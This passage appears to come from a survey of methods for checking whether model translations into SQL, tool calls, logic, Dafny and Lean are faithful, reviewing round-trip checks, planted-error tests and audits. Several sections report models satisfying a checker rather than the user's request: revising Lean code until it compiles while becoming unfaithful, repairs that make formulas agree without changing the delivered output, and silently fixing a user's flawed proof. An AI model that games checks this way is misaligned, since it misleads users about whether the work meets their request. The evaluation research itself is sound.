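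The two methods make different mistakes. In one problem, the task is to multiply 6 by the recurring decimal 0.666…, and the answer is 4. A prover treats a correct formalization as equivalent to the useless statement "4 = 4", because both are true. Translating "4 = 4" back into English exposes the error. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also finds logical equivalence of whole statements too coarse, and proposes a stricter relation that preserves the role of each part of a statement.

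Reconstruction can also miss errors. Isabelle has two symbols for powers, and one of them works only when the exponent is a natural number. Both are translated back into English as "power", so a formula with the wrong symbol can produce a perfect reconstruction. Li, Wu and colleagues give this as an example of why the backward step is easier than the forward step. The backward step is easier here because it discards the difference between the two symbols, which the check would need to detect the error.

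### Recent work on queries and tool calls

Choosing among candidates is still a central problem in text-to-SQL. *JudgeSQL* (2025) calls it the key challenge and trains a model to judge candidate queries in pairs. *DPC* (2026) addresses the case where the system can't be trained further. A judge that reads the question and the query together can use more information than a backward model, but it can also favor a wrong query because it looks plausible.

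The round trip has recently been used to clean training data for tool calls, in which a model operates other software. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes DiGiT-TC, a system that writes the tool calls first. It might write one call that looks up a film's showtimes and another that books a ticket for the first showing. A model then writes a user request that would require these calls but deliberately leaves some of them unstated, such as "I want to book a ticket."

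Finally, a model works out the calls again from the request and the list of tools. DiGiT-TC discards the example if the new calls are missing any of the basic details in the originals, but additional details don't matter. If the example passes, the new calls replace the originals in the training data.

Like the SciTrek filter, this output-side check tests the wording of an invented request, not a model's reading of a real one. The researchers trained models on 2,000 examples with and without the filter. On multi-turn conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, accuracy was 28.5% with the filter and 25.4% without it. On long conversations, it was 31.0% with the filter and 24.0% without it. A language-model judge screened the finished training conversations whether or not the filter was used, so the round trip seems to have removed bad examples that the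 judge would have let through.

### Why a ranking doesn't provide a pass mark

A ranking method picks a winner even when every candidate is wrong. In Yin and Neubig's DJANGO experiment, the parser's first choice was wrong 22.7% of the time, and the 14 additional candidates included a correct program in fewer than a third of those cases. That left 16.0% of the lists with no correct program, which accounts for about four fifths of the reranker's final error rate of 19.8%. No ranking method could have fixed those errors. Candidates from one model tend to share its misreadings, so every query on the manager's list might treat "since March" as "in March".

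*Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) includes a simple selection prompt that gives a model a checklist for comparing SQL queries. The prompt instructs the model to choose the first query if none meets all the requirements.

Scores for different requests aren't comparable, so a minimum score is an unreliable way to decide when to refuse to answer. Suppose the manager begins the request with "I'm planning a mailing, so". Neither query helps the backward model predict this phrase. If the phrase has a probability of one in 10,000, both scores fall by 9.2. Query B still beats query A, but its score is now −15.7, far below the −7.6 that query A, the wrong query, had for the shorter request. Any minimum score that accepts query B for the longer request would therefore also accept query A for the shorter one.

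Yin and Neubig's examples from CONALA show the same problem. For a request to download a file and save it under a given name, the correct program had a backward score no better than −31.4. For "Removing duplicates in list 't'", an incorrect program scored −15.5. Reranking chose the right program both times, but no pass mark on the backward score could have accepted the first program and rejected the second. Dividing the score by the number of words in the request reduces the effect of length, but an unusual name or irrelevant remark in the request will still lower the score of a correct output.

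Converting the scores into percentages doesn't help either, because a percentage shows only how far a candidate is ahead of the others on the list. In the original example, multiplying the forward and backward probabilities gives 0.0005 for query A and 0.0015 for query B, so B gets 75% of the total. If B were missing and the only alternative to A were a query that ignores dates, with a product of 0.00002, A would get 96% even though it is still wrong.

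Choosing a pass mark requires examples of right and wrong single outputs, and a count of how many of each the check accepts. Tests with planted errors supply these.

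## Tests with deliberately planted errors

Researchers plant an error by changing the meaning of a known-correct output in one way, then run the check on both versions. The results show how often the check catches planted errors and how often it wrongly flags correct outputs, which correlations and rankings can't show.

A researcher or a program chooses the planted errors, so the model has no particular tendency to make them itself. Shared errors will therefore be rare in these tests, and some checks will look better than they would in normal use, where the mistakes are the model's own.

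### Single edits to logical formulas

Clark and Katz ran the largest of these tests for *FOL-Proof*, published in November 2026. They studied translation from English into first-order logic, which builds statements from properties, relations, and phrases such as "for every" and "there is". They took their correct formulas from two datasets for testing reasoning: ProofWriter, which contains short facts and rules about people and animals, and PrOntoQA, which contains statements about which categories things belong to.

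A program made one edit at a time to a correct formula. The table shows the main kinds of edit, applied to the rule "If someone is luminous and admires the otter, they are not placid."

| Edit | What the altered formula means |
|---|---|
| Reverse a relation | If someone is luminous and the otter admires them, they are not placid. |
| Remove a negation | If someone is luminous and admires the otter, they are placid. |
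| Reverse the implication | If someone is not placid, they are luminous and admire the otter. |
| Delete a condition | If someone is luminous, they are not placid. |
| Swap the quantifier | For at least one individual, being luminous and admiring the otter implies not being placid. |
| Replace a name | If someone is luminous and admires the crane, they are not placid. |
| Replace a property | If someone is calm and admires the otter, they are not placid. |

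Editing 4,297 correct formulas from ProofWriter produced 21,584 altered ones, and editing 9,494 from PrOntoQA produced 27,255. The SMT solver Z3 confirmed that every edit changed the formula's meaning.

Clark and Katz suspected that these short sentences would be too easy, so they built a third dataset, LongFaithCheck. It has 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, each with 7 to 10 predicates (properties or relations). Half of the formulas are correct, and the other half contain one edit each.

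They tested several kinds of check:

- The output-side loop turns the formula into English and back into a formula, then has Z3 compare the two formulas. It adapts the closed-loop tests that Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) introduced in *∀uto∃val*.
- Three request-side checks turn the formula into English and compare the result with the original sentence. They use word overlap, entailment in both directions, or clause coverage, in which a model looks for clauses that are missing or added.
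- A combined check, adapted from Amrollahi and colleagues, requires a formula to pass both the entailment test and the output-side loop.
- A direct judge reads the sentence and the formula together, without a reconstruction.

Three small models ran each check: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The table shows the results for Qwen, as percentages.

| Check | ProofWriter: false alarms | ProofWriter: caught | PrOntoQA: false alarms | PrOntoQA: caught | LongFaithCheck: false alarms | LongFaithCheck: caught |
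|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output-side loop | 10 | 22 | 7 | 17 | 95 | 96 |
| Word overlap | 72 | 83 | 59 | 87 | 67 | 76 |
| Entailment | 60 | 81 | 30 | 78 | 62 | 72 |
| Entailment and loop | 63 | 85 | 36 | 82 | 96 | 99 |
| Clause coverage | 47 | 86 | 2 | 98 | 41 | 68 |
| Direct judge | 20 | 98 | 5 | 98 | 1 | 50 |

### Why the output-side loop missed most edits

On ProofWriter, the loop accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. On PrOntoQA, a majority vote of the three models accepted 94.2% of the correct formulas and rejected 16.0% of the altered ones. These results are close to what we would expect from the earlier argument about output-side comparison, since an altered formula passes whenever the model's description of it and its translation of that description are both accurate.

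The loop did reject altered formulas somewhat more often than correct ones, possibly because many edits produce strange rules, which a model may turn back into sensible ones. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) found a similar tendency in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. They had models translate English statements about Java code into assertions, conditions that a program can check as it runs. GPT-oss's first attempt was right 85.3% of the time on ordinary statements, but 54.5% of the time on statements that described deliberately wrong assertions. For Qwen2.5-Coder, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 16.7%. The researchers concluded that models are biased toward assertions that look valid.

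Suppose a model misreads 20% of requests. At Qwen's rates on ProofWriter, about 18% of the outputs that pass the round-trip check would be wrong, compared with 6% for clause coverage and under 1% for the direct judge.

The loop was slightly more useful when added to the entailment test. Among ProofWriter formulas that passed that test, the loop caught 19% of the altered ones and rejected 7% of the correct ones. The figures for PrOntoQA were 19% and 8%.

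### Why long sentences reversed the results

On LongFaithCheck, the majority vote using the output-side loop accepted 0.9% of the correct formulas and 1.2% of the altered ones. Its 98.8% rejection rate for altered formulas therefore doesn't show that it can detect errors, since it rejected correct formulas about as often.

The loop's last step, in which a small model translates a long English sentence into logic, probably explains most of this. When Clark and Katz gave the same three models this task in a separate test, only 23% of the formulas were correct and 43% weren't well formed. A loop that ends with this step will reject most formulas, whether they are right or wrong.

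The direct judge changed in the opposite direction. Qwen caught 98% of the edits on ProofWriter but only 50% on LongFaithCheck, while its false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 1%. Each extra predicate makes the loop more likely to reject a formula, because the loop requires that nothing change during the round trip. The judge accepts a formula unless it detects a difference, and one wrong detail is easier to overlook among ten than among two.

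### Clause coverage against a direct judge

Whether the direct judge does better than clause coverage depends on the model. On ProofWriter, the direct judge caught 98% of the edits with Qwen, 54% with Phi and 42% with Mistral, while clause coverage caught between 75% and 86% with all three.

Balanced accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It is the average of the share of correct formulas accepted and the share of altered ones rejected. On the two datasets of short sentences, clause coverage scored higher than the direct judge in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On LongFaithCheck, the direct judge scored higher with Qwen and Phi, and clause coverage with Mistral. Comparing two English texts may be easier for a weak model than comparing English with logic, but the benefit disappears when the model can't describe a long formula reliably.

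The clause-coverage check adapts Monty, a tool Liu and colleagues built for their Java assertions. Monty gives a model the surrounding code and has it score how well the clauses match, from −1 to 1. It averages eight scores and accepts an assertion if the average is at least 0.6. Clark and Katz kept the 0.6 threshold, but their sentences had no surrounding code.

The code context seems to matter. Liu and colleagues measured the chance that a correct assertion scores higher than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Monty's full method scored 0.659, compared with 0.618 without the code context, 0.622 for a direct judge and 0.610 for a simpler round trip. All four are much closer to guessing than to a perfect 1.

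One of their examples shows an error that clause coverage can't catch. The request was that after an element is inserted into a list, the value at that position should be the inserted element. One candidate assertion crashed if the element was "null", Java's marker for a missing object. Its English description was only that the two values were equal, with no mention of whether the comparison was safe. That matched the request, so the assertion received a perfect score. Monty found the problem only by running the assertion on test inputs.

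### Word overlap

The word-overlap check rejected most formulas of both kinds. It uses TF-IDF, a score that gives rare words more weight and ignores word order. "The otter admires the crane" and "The crane admires the otter" therefore get a perfect similarity score. A correct paraphrase can get a low one.

Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) proposed this check in *VeriTrans*, a system that translates written requirements into logic. They state that it doesn't test whether the request and its reconstruction mean the same thing. In their system, the backward step receives a fixed wording for every variable, so a correct reconstruction tends to reuse the words of the request.

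Their own results were better, though they concern errors that the system made itself. The table groups 2,100 requirements by similarity score.

| Similarity score | Requirements | Formula equivalent to the correct one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90 or more | 800 | 98.3% |
| 80 to 90 | 471 | 95.6% |
| 70 to 80 | 277 | 85.2% |
| Below 70 | 552 | 54.1% |

A pass mark of 70 would catch about 77% of the wrong formulas, with a false-alarm rate of about 17%. But these figures conflict with another result from Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, who also checked whether each formula gave the right answer to the question "Can all these requirements be met at once?" Accuracy stayed at about 94% however high they set the pass mark. Equivalent formulas always give the same answer to that question, so accuracy should have been at least 98.3% among the requirements scoring 90 or more.

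### A rival that derives the readings from a grammar

Clark and Katz ran all these checks to compare them with their own method, which doesn't reconstruct the request. It analyzes the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules, and turns each reading into a formula. Z3 then compares these formulas with the model's. For "Every student read a book", one reading is that each student read some book, and another is that there is one book they all read. The model's formula passes if it matches either. If the method finds no match, it rejects the formula only after trying every reading it can convert, and otherwise abstains.

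The method made no mistakes on any of the three datasets of planted errors. Part of that result may be automatic, because Clark and Katz describe the 4,297 ProofWriter formulas as "certified", which seems to mean that their method had already accepted them. They also wrote conversion rules for each dataset with help from a language model and tested the rules on cases from the datasets, so a new kind of text would need new rules.

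The method's main drawback is abstention. Before making any edits, Clark and Katz ran it on 8,049 correct ProofWriter formulas, and it abstained on 22%. Abstentions add up when a question depends on several sentences. When every sentence had to pass, the system answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter's questions, all correctly. Without any check of meaning, it answered 90% and got 85% of those right.

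The basic version doesn't handle most relative clauses or the full meaning of tenses. The shop manager's request, "Show me the customers who have not ordered since March", has a relative clause and depends on tense, so the method would probably abstain on it.

A rejection alone also did little to help fix an error. Clark and Katz gave a model up to three attempts to repair each of 500 rejected formulas. It succeeded 4.8% of the time when told only that the formula was wrong, and 22.8% when given a diagnosis. Showing it the nearest acceptable formulas raised this to 62.6%, but that meant showing it the answer.

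### Planted errors and the models' own errors

Clark and Katz also tested the checks on formulas that the three small models had written. Many of the wrong formulas weren't well formed, and a simple syntax test had higher balanced accuracy than the best round trip, with 89.2% against 86.0% on ProofWriter and 77.9% against 63.9% on LongFaithCheck. The syntax test would catch none of the planted errors, because every altered formula is well formed.

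The output-side loop did better on the models' own errors than on planted ones, even with syntax errors excluded. The PrOntoQA results imply that with Qwen it caught at least 41% of the wrong but well-formed formulas, compared with 17% of the planted errors, at a similar false-alarm rate. This fits the earlier observation that text that is hard to formalize once is often hard to formalize again. Planted errors can therefore make an output-side loop look worse than it is.

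The study has other limits. All three models are small and far behind today's best, which would probably translate and describe long formulas much more reliably. Better models would reduce the output-side loop's false alarms, but they would also preserve more of the planted errors. The competing checks are adaptations that lack some of the original features, such as Monty's code context and averaging. Clark and Katz also compared these checks with a method they had invented themselves.

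### Clover

Sun and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind in 2023, using GPT-4. Their system, Clover, takes a program, a plain-language description of what it should do, and a formal specification, which lists conditions that must hold before and after the program runs. It makes six checks, two for each pair of these items.

In the first check, a verifier proves that the program meets its specification. Each of the other five checks regenerates one item from another and compares the new version with the original. GPT-4 compares descriptions, a formal tool compares specifications, and Clover compares programs by running them on five test inputs. Clover accepts the three items only if all six checks pass.

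The researchers wrote 60 textbook-level programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and made four incorrect variants of each. The verifier alone accepts all 240 variants. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) and none of the incorrect variants. When each check had ten attempts and needed only one success, Clover accepted 52 correct programs (87%) and still no incorrect ones.

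Some variants change both the program and its specification, so that the two match each other but not the description. These variants most resemble a misread request. The table shows how often the five regeneration checks rejected them and how often they rejected the correct programs.

| Item regenerated | Correct, one attempt | Correct, ten attempts | Altered, one attempt | Altered, ten attempts |
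|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Description from program | 3% | 0% | 72% | 67% |
| Description from specification | 0% | 0% | 70% | 45% |
| Program from description | 18% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| Specification from description | 15% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Program from specification | 12% | 5% | 55% | 45% |

Two of the checks regenerate the description and compare it with the original. They rarely rejected a correct program but missed more than a quarter of the altered ones. Sun and colleagues found that when GPT-4 compared two descriptions that didn't contradict each other, it often overlooked missing or added information.

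The checks that start from the description caught nearly all the altered programs. They aren't round trips, because they repeat the forward step from the original request. They also benefit most from the absence of shared errors, because if GPT-4 had misread the description the first time, it might have misread it the same way again.

GPT-4's ten attempts were far from independent. The check caught 72% of errors on one attempt and 67% on all ten. If the attempts had been independent, it would have caught about 4% on all ten.

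#### Weakened specifications

Another set of variants weakened the specification but left the program and description unchanged. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. If the list is 2, 5 and 3, 5 meets this requirement, but so does 1,000. Describing the specification in English and comparing the new description with the original caught only 24 of these 60 errors.

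Even that result may be partly luck. In another set, Sun and colleagues weakened the description to match the specification, so this comparison should have passed, but it also failed for 24 of 60. With ten attempts, the check rejected 22% of the mismatched pairs and 7% of the matched ones, so it distinguished them only weakly.

No incorrect variant passed all six checks, but only 60 variants resembled a misread request, so the true acceptance rate for such variants could be as high as about 5%. Clover also found real errors in an outside collection of Dafny programs. It rejected 9 of the 33 programs it could handle, and 6 of those 9 were incorrect.

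### Does hiding the request help?

The tool claimcheck tests the precaution, also used by Clover, of hiding the original request from the backward step. It compares a written requirement with a Dafny lemma, a formal statement meant to guarantee it. Socket's page for *claimcheck* (2026) reports a test with 36 such pairs, including 8 with deliberately bad lemmas. Some were trivially true, and others guaranteed less than the requirement.

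Accuracy was 96.3% over three runs when one model described the lemmas and another compared the descriptions with the requirements. It was 86.1% when one model did both jobs in a single prompt, and 69.4% when Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, received the same prompt. Approving everything would have scored 77.8%, which is higher than Claude Code's score.

This supports hiding the request, but the versions also differed in their models and instructions, and two of them ran only once. The results also don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

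### VeriEquivBench

Clover was weakest at judging whether a specification was detailed enough. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) replaced that judgment with a proof in *VeriEquivBench*, a set of 2,389 programming problems. Their equivalence score requires the Dafny verifier to prove that the program meets its specification and that the specification allows no other result.

For the second proof, the verifier takes an arbitrary result that meets the specification and tries to show that this result must equal the program's. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, but its specification says only that the result must be at least *a*. When *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the program returns 5, but 3 also meets the specification, so the proof fails.

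Only 61.3% of Clover's own examples passed, as did 76.2% and 43.1% of the examples in two other Dafny collections. Sun and colleagues had checked their correct examples by hand, so the failures suggest that people also overlook gaps in specifications.

But at least one failure looks like a false alarm. The rejected specification was for a program that swaps the first and last elements of an array, and Zeng and colleagues fixed it by adding that the array's length stays the same. Dafny arrays can't change length, so the original specification looks correct.

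The equivalence score doesn't use the request, which is also the main weakness of output-side comparison. When models wrote both the program and the specification for new problems, GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, at 2.65%. In many of its passing answers, the program and specification matched each other, but both were for a simplified problem instead of the one in the request.

Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step that translates the specification back into English so the user can confirm that it matches their request. In a test, Grok 4 translated specifications that had already passed a filter, and Claude 4 judged 83% of the translations successful. If all the specifications were correct, about one in six would have caused a false alarm.

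### Rates by type of error

Clark and Katz don't report separate catch rates for negation, quantifiers, argument order and the other edits. Mohammad and Sheikh do report rates by type of error, but for their own method, another alternative to the round trip. It tests a formal statement with probes, which are related statements that should or shouldn't follow from it. They tested it on DriftBench, a set of 2,183 English statements paired with formal versions in Lean, some containing controlled errors. A single well-aimed probe had about a 62% chance of exposing an error in the quantifiers, a 55% chance for an error in the hypotheses, and a 31% chance for the hardest of the four types of error.

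Using many probes, the method caught 89.6% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. A language-model judge caught 63.3%, and Lean's type checker caught 41.2%. The type checker's result is odd because Mohammad and Sheikh define these errors as ones that leave a statement well typed. Some of the errors in the benchmark must have been easier to catch than the definition suggests.

The table below gives catch rates as percentages, with false-alarm rates in parentheses. A dash means the study doesn't report a figure. The rows from Clark and Katz are for Qwen and use clause coverage as the request-side comparison. The rows from Sun and colleagues are for one attempt.

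| Planted error | Study | Request-side comparison | Output-side comparison | Direct judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One edit to a short fact or rule | Clark and Katz, ProofWriter | 86 (47) | 22 (10) | 98 (20) |
| One edit to a statement about categories | Clark and Katz, PrOntoQA | 98 (2) | 17 (7) | 98 (5) |
| One edit to a long sentence | Clark and Katz, LongFaithCheck | 68 (41) | 96 (95) | 50 (1) |
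| Weakened specification | Sun and colleagues | 40 (0) | – | – |
| Specification altered to match an altered program | Sun and colleagues | 70 (0) | – | – |
| Program altered along with its specification | Sun and colleagues | 72 (3) | – | – |
| Description altered, program unchanged | Sun and colleagues | 95 (3) | – | – |

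## Audits of systems that translate mathematics and law into logic

Some systems use a round trip to filter their outputs. They add outputs that pass to a dataset or library and repair or discard the rest. The errors in these outputs come from the model itself, so shared errors are more likely than in tests with planted errors. But there is usually no correct formula to compare with, so auditors have to judge the filter's decisions by another method, and the accuracy of that method limits the accuracy of the audit.

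### Texas statutes

Amrollahi and colleagues formalized 150 traffic rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 hunting and fishing rules from the Parks and Wildlife Code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each ran the output-side loop described earlier, using a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates.

On the first pass, a solver found the two formulas equivalent for 45% to 66% of rules, depending on the model and the legal code. When the formulas differed, a model read the statute, both formulas and the reconstruction, then identified the first faulty step and explained the mistake. The system redid that step using the explanation, regenerated everything after it, and compared the formulas again. It could do this up to three times.

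The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones: redoing a randomly chosen step and starting over from the statute. The table shows the percentage of rules that passed in the end.

| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start over | Step chosen by the same model | Step chosen by Claude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | – |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
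| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | – |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 66.2 | 76.6 | 84.4 | 77.9 | 94.7 |

GPT-5.2 did worse when it used its own diagnoses than when it started over. It attributed the error to the first formalization in 83% of attempts on traffic rules and 97% of attempts on wildlife rules, so it kept redoing all three steps. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 made the repairs, more rules passed, and the number of model calls per repair fell from 14.6 to 7.9 on traffic rules and from 26.4 to 6.1 on wildlife rules.

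#### Did the repairs improve the formulas?

A repair can make the two formulas agree without changing the one the user receives. About three quarters of Claude's repairs to its own traffic rules did not change that formula, and the share of repairs aimed at the last step grew from 41% in the first round to 71% in the third.

Amrollahi and colleagues checked whether rules that passed the solver's test were more faithful by comparing each statute with its reconstruction, using the entailment classifier described earlier. They counted a rule as drifting if the classifier labeled the two texts contradictory or unrelated. With their full repair method, rules that failed the test drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. Across all the repair methods, about 16% of passing rules drifted.

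The lowest of those ratios comes from Claude's traffic rules, where 3 of the 22 failing rules drifted, compared with 12 of the 128 passing ones. If one fewer failing rule had drifted, the two rates would have been about equal.

The counts also give a rough catch rate for the solver's test. Across both models and both codes, the test rejected 23 of the full method's 80 drifted results (29%) and 52 of the 373 that didn't drift (14%). If drift were a perfect measure of misreading, rejecting these results would reduce the share of misread rules only from 18% to 15%.

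Better diagnosis also reduced drift only modestly. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures, 24 more rules passed across the two codes, but the number of drifting rules, including both those that passed and those that failed, fell only from 44 to 38.

Drift is a weak measure, though. The classifier is a small, general-purpose model, and the researchers warn that shared wording can mislead it and that its results on legal text are noisy. It called 42% of the passing reconstructions equivalent to their statutes, barely more than the 38% of failing ones. It also isn't given the formula, so it counts a poor description of a faithful formula as drift and can miss an error if the same mistake is made in writing the formula and in describing it. Checking the formulas by hand would show whether they are faithful, but Amrollahi and colleagues considered that impractical at this scale.

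#### Rules that no repair could fix

Every repair method failed on 26 of the rules. The researchers read these by hand and found four recurring patterns, which this invented rule illustrates: "When towing at night or in fog, a driver must stay 200 feet behind a fire engine, and otherwise 100 feet, unless an officer waves the driver through."

- **Missing vocabulary:** If there is no predicate for an officer's wave, the two formulas may use different substitutes.
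- **Compound conditions:** One formula may require towing in both night and fog, while the other requires it only at night.
- **Exceptions:** The back-translation may turn permission to pass into a duty to pass.
- **Thresholds that depend on something else:** A formula may keep one of the distances and lose the condition that determines which applies.

The system also formalizes each rule by itself. If another section of the code defines "fire engine" or suspends the rule during a parade, the formalization leaves that out, and the round-trip check doesn't detect the omission.

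### Filters for mathematical problems

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FMC*, used a round-trip check to build a collection of olympiad problems in Lean. DeepSeek-R1 translated each problem into Lean, and Lean checked that the result was well formed. DeepSeek-R1 then translated the Lean back into English and judged whether the two English problems were mathematically the same. Of the 4,798 non-geometry problems, 4,481 produced well-formed Lean and 3,922 passed the comparison.

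They call the resulting 81.7% the accuracy of their formalization, but it is the gate's pass rate. A smaller experiment shows how much accuracy and pass rate can differ. DeepSeek-R1 produced well-formed Lean for 58 of 100 random problems, which included geometry. The published precision and recall figures imply that 32 of these 58 were right and 26 wrong. Three models then compared the original problems with DeepSeek-R1's reconstructions.

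| Model making the comparison | Wrong versions caught | Right versions rejected | Accepted versions that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 of 26 (50%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 13 of 43 (30%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 of 26 (73%) | 8 of 32 (25%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 32 (3%) | 23 of 54 (43%) |

The catch rate ranged from 12% to 73% depending only on which model made the comparison. All three models are now old, but the result shows how much a gate can depend on its final step.

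The finished collection is probably more than 70% correct, because DeepSeek-R1 handled geometry especially badly. One geometry problem passed even though its formal version omitted the requirement that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. Bad versions of other problems also passed. In one, the task is to count the ways a magician can distribute 100 numbered cards among three boxes so that a certain trick works. The Lean version defines all three boxes as empty, then asserts that three boxes contain cards, and it omits the counting question entirely.

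#### Repair using the difference between two English texts

FMC's repair method is better targeted than the one for Texas statutes because it changes the output the user receives, for a reason that comes from the user's own request. When the comparison fails, the model receives the original problem, its failed translation and the reason for the rejection, then writes a new Lean version.

The test covered 57 problems. Eight problems that had failed the comparison passed on a second attempt with the explanation, and none did without it. The final pass rates were 91.2% with the explanation and 80.7% without it. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the translations and explanations and also gave the final verdicts, so some revised translations may have passed without being correct.

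Sampling has the same problem. Making five translations of each problem instead of one raised the pass rate from 59.6% to 91.2%. If a judge misses half of all wrong translations and its verdicts are independent, it has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five wrong but well-formed translations. The higher pass rate therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from correct translations.

#### FormalMATH

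*FormalMATH* (2025) is a collection ranging from high-school olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems. It also uses back-translation and model judgments as a filter, as Mei and Douglas (2026) note in *Beyond LLM Judge*. Xie and colleagues compared two problems in both FMC and FormalMATH and found the formal versions largely consistent and accurate, but one of the FormalMATH versions they print contains a mistake that is easy to miss in English.

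The problem asks for every function *f* that satisfies this equation for all real numbers *x* and *y*:

```
f(f(x) + y) = f(x² − y) + 4y·f(x)
```

The equation has two solutions: *f* is zero everywhere, or *f*(*x*) is *x*² everywhere. FMC's version has this conclusion. FormalMATH's version is false because it states that the equation holds if and only if, for every *x*, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or *x*². That condition also allows a function that equals *x*² for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, which doesn't solve the equation: when *x* is 1 and *y* is 3, the left side is 16 and the right side is 12.

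A back-translation might end "*f*(*x*) = 0 or *f*(*x*) = *x*² for all *x*". Most readers would take this to be the correct answer, but the English is ambiguous exactly where the formal version is wrong.

### How far compiling overstates faithfulness

Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed (that it "compiles"), but not that it means what the user wanted. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 227 statements from four university textbooks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compared the English and the Lean directly, without back-translation, and a translation passed only if it compiled and both models scored it at least 9 out of 10.

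To validate this standard, three people reviewed a sample of 59 cases without seeing the models' scores. The standard matched the majority's judgment in 54 cases.

The main system was GPT-5.2 with a search tool, a specialized translation model and error messages from Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the textbook statements but passed for only 57.7%. The human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were unfaithful.

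Error messages from Lean caused much of the gap. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, 45 of which passed. With the error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The number of good translations nearly tripled, but the number that compiled and failed rose from 9 to 76. The model was revising its work to satisfy Lean, which doesn't check statements against the user's request. Repairing a formula until it passes an output-side loop carries the same risk.

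Some of these errors would be hard to detect in a reconstruction. One textbook states that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a literal translation but is false, because Lean's mathematical library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix without one. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the conditions without containing the identity. An English description of the Lean version could repeat "closed under products and inverses" and match the textbook despite the error.

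#### Translating a proof

A model can also repair the user's argument while translating it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true inequality with a faulty proof and asked for that proof in Lean. ChatGPT fixed the proof's mistaken factorization and returned a correct proof. This is useful for checking whether the inequality is true, but it misleads a user who wants to know whether their own argument works.

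They also found mismatches between OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and its Lean version. For one estimate, the written proof uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, but it doesn't confirm this step of the written proof. An accurate back-translation of the Lean theorem would contain "five", so comparing it with the written proof could reveal the difference.

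#### An old judge and newer models

Zhang and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model.

Most of the remaining gap came from the judge rather than from misunderstanding. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations that had compiled. They attributed 32 rejections to the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements, 7 to one or both of those causes, and only 4 to translation errors.

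Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and in an earlier test the review missed about one in six human-confirmed errors. But Lean also proved that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs where GPT-5.2 had given them different grades. GPT-5.2 gave two essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2.

Only 7% of the rejections were real translation errors, which is the effect of low error rates described earlier. A check that was useful for one generation of models can mostly reject correct work from the next.

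### A library of mathematical functions

Mei and Douglas are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions into Lean. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes this online reference, which contains 8,833 numbered equations. Their paper reports 1,326 equations stated in Lean. Of these, 1,142 have complete proofs and 641 have passed the checks for faithfulness. At least 501 equations therefore have a complete proof but have not been confirmed to match the original.

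The project uses several checks:

- **Back-translation:** Gemini 3.1 Pro describes the Lean statement in English, listing its variables, constraints and symbols. It doesn't see the original equation or any comments in the Lean code. GPT-5.5 then compares the description with the original. It also receives a list of constraints from earlier in the source, so that it doesn't treat a standard assumption as an addition.
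- **Direct inspection:** GPT-5.5 compares the original equation with the Lean statement.
- **Numerical check:** A program substitutes sample values and tests whether the Lean statement holds.
- **Vacuity check:** A program looks for statements that are trivially true or true only because their assumptions contradict each other. One method replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the old proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory, because anything follows from a contradiction.

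#### The zeros of a Fresnel integral

One entry in the reference describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral *C*(*z*), meaning the complex numbers *z* = *x* + *iy* for which *C*(*z*) = 0. It lists the zeros with positive *x* and *y* in order of increasing absolute value and gives approximate positions for the later ones. The Lean version instead ordered them by their real part, *x*. It also assumed that the list contained every zero with positive *x* and *y*.

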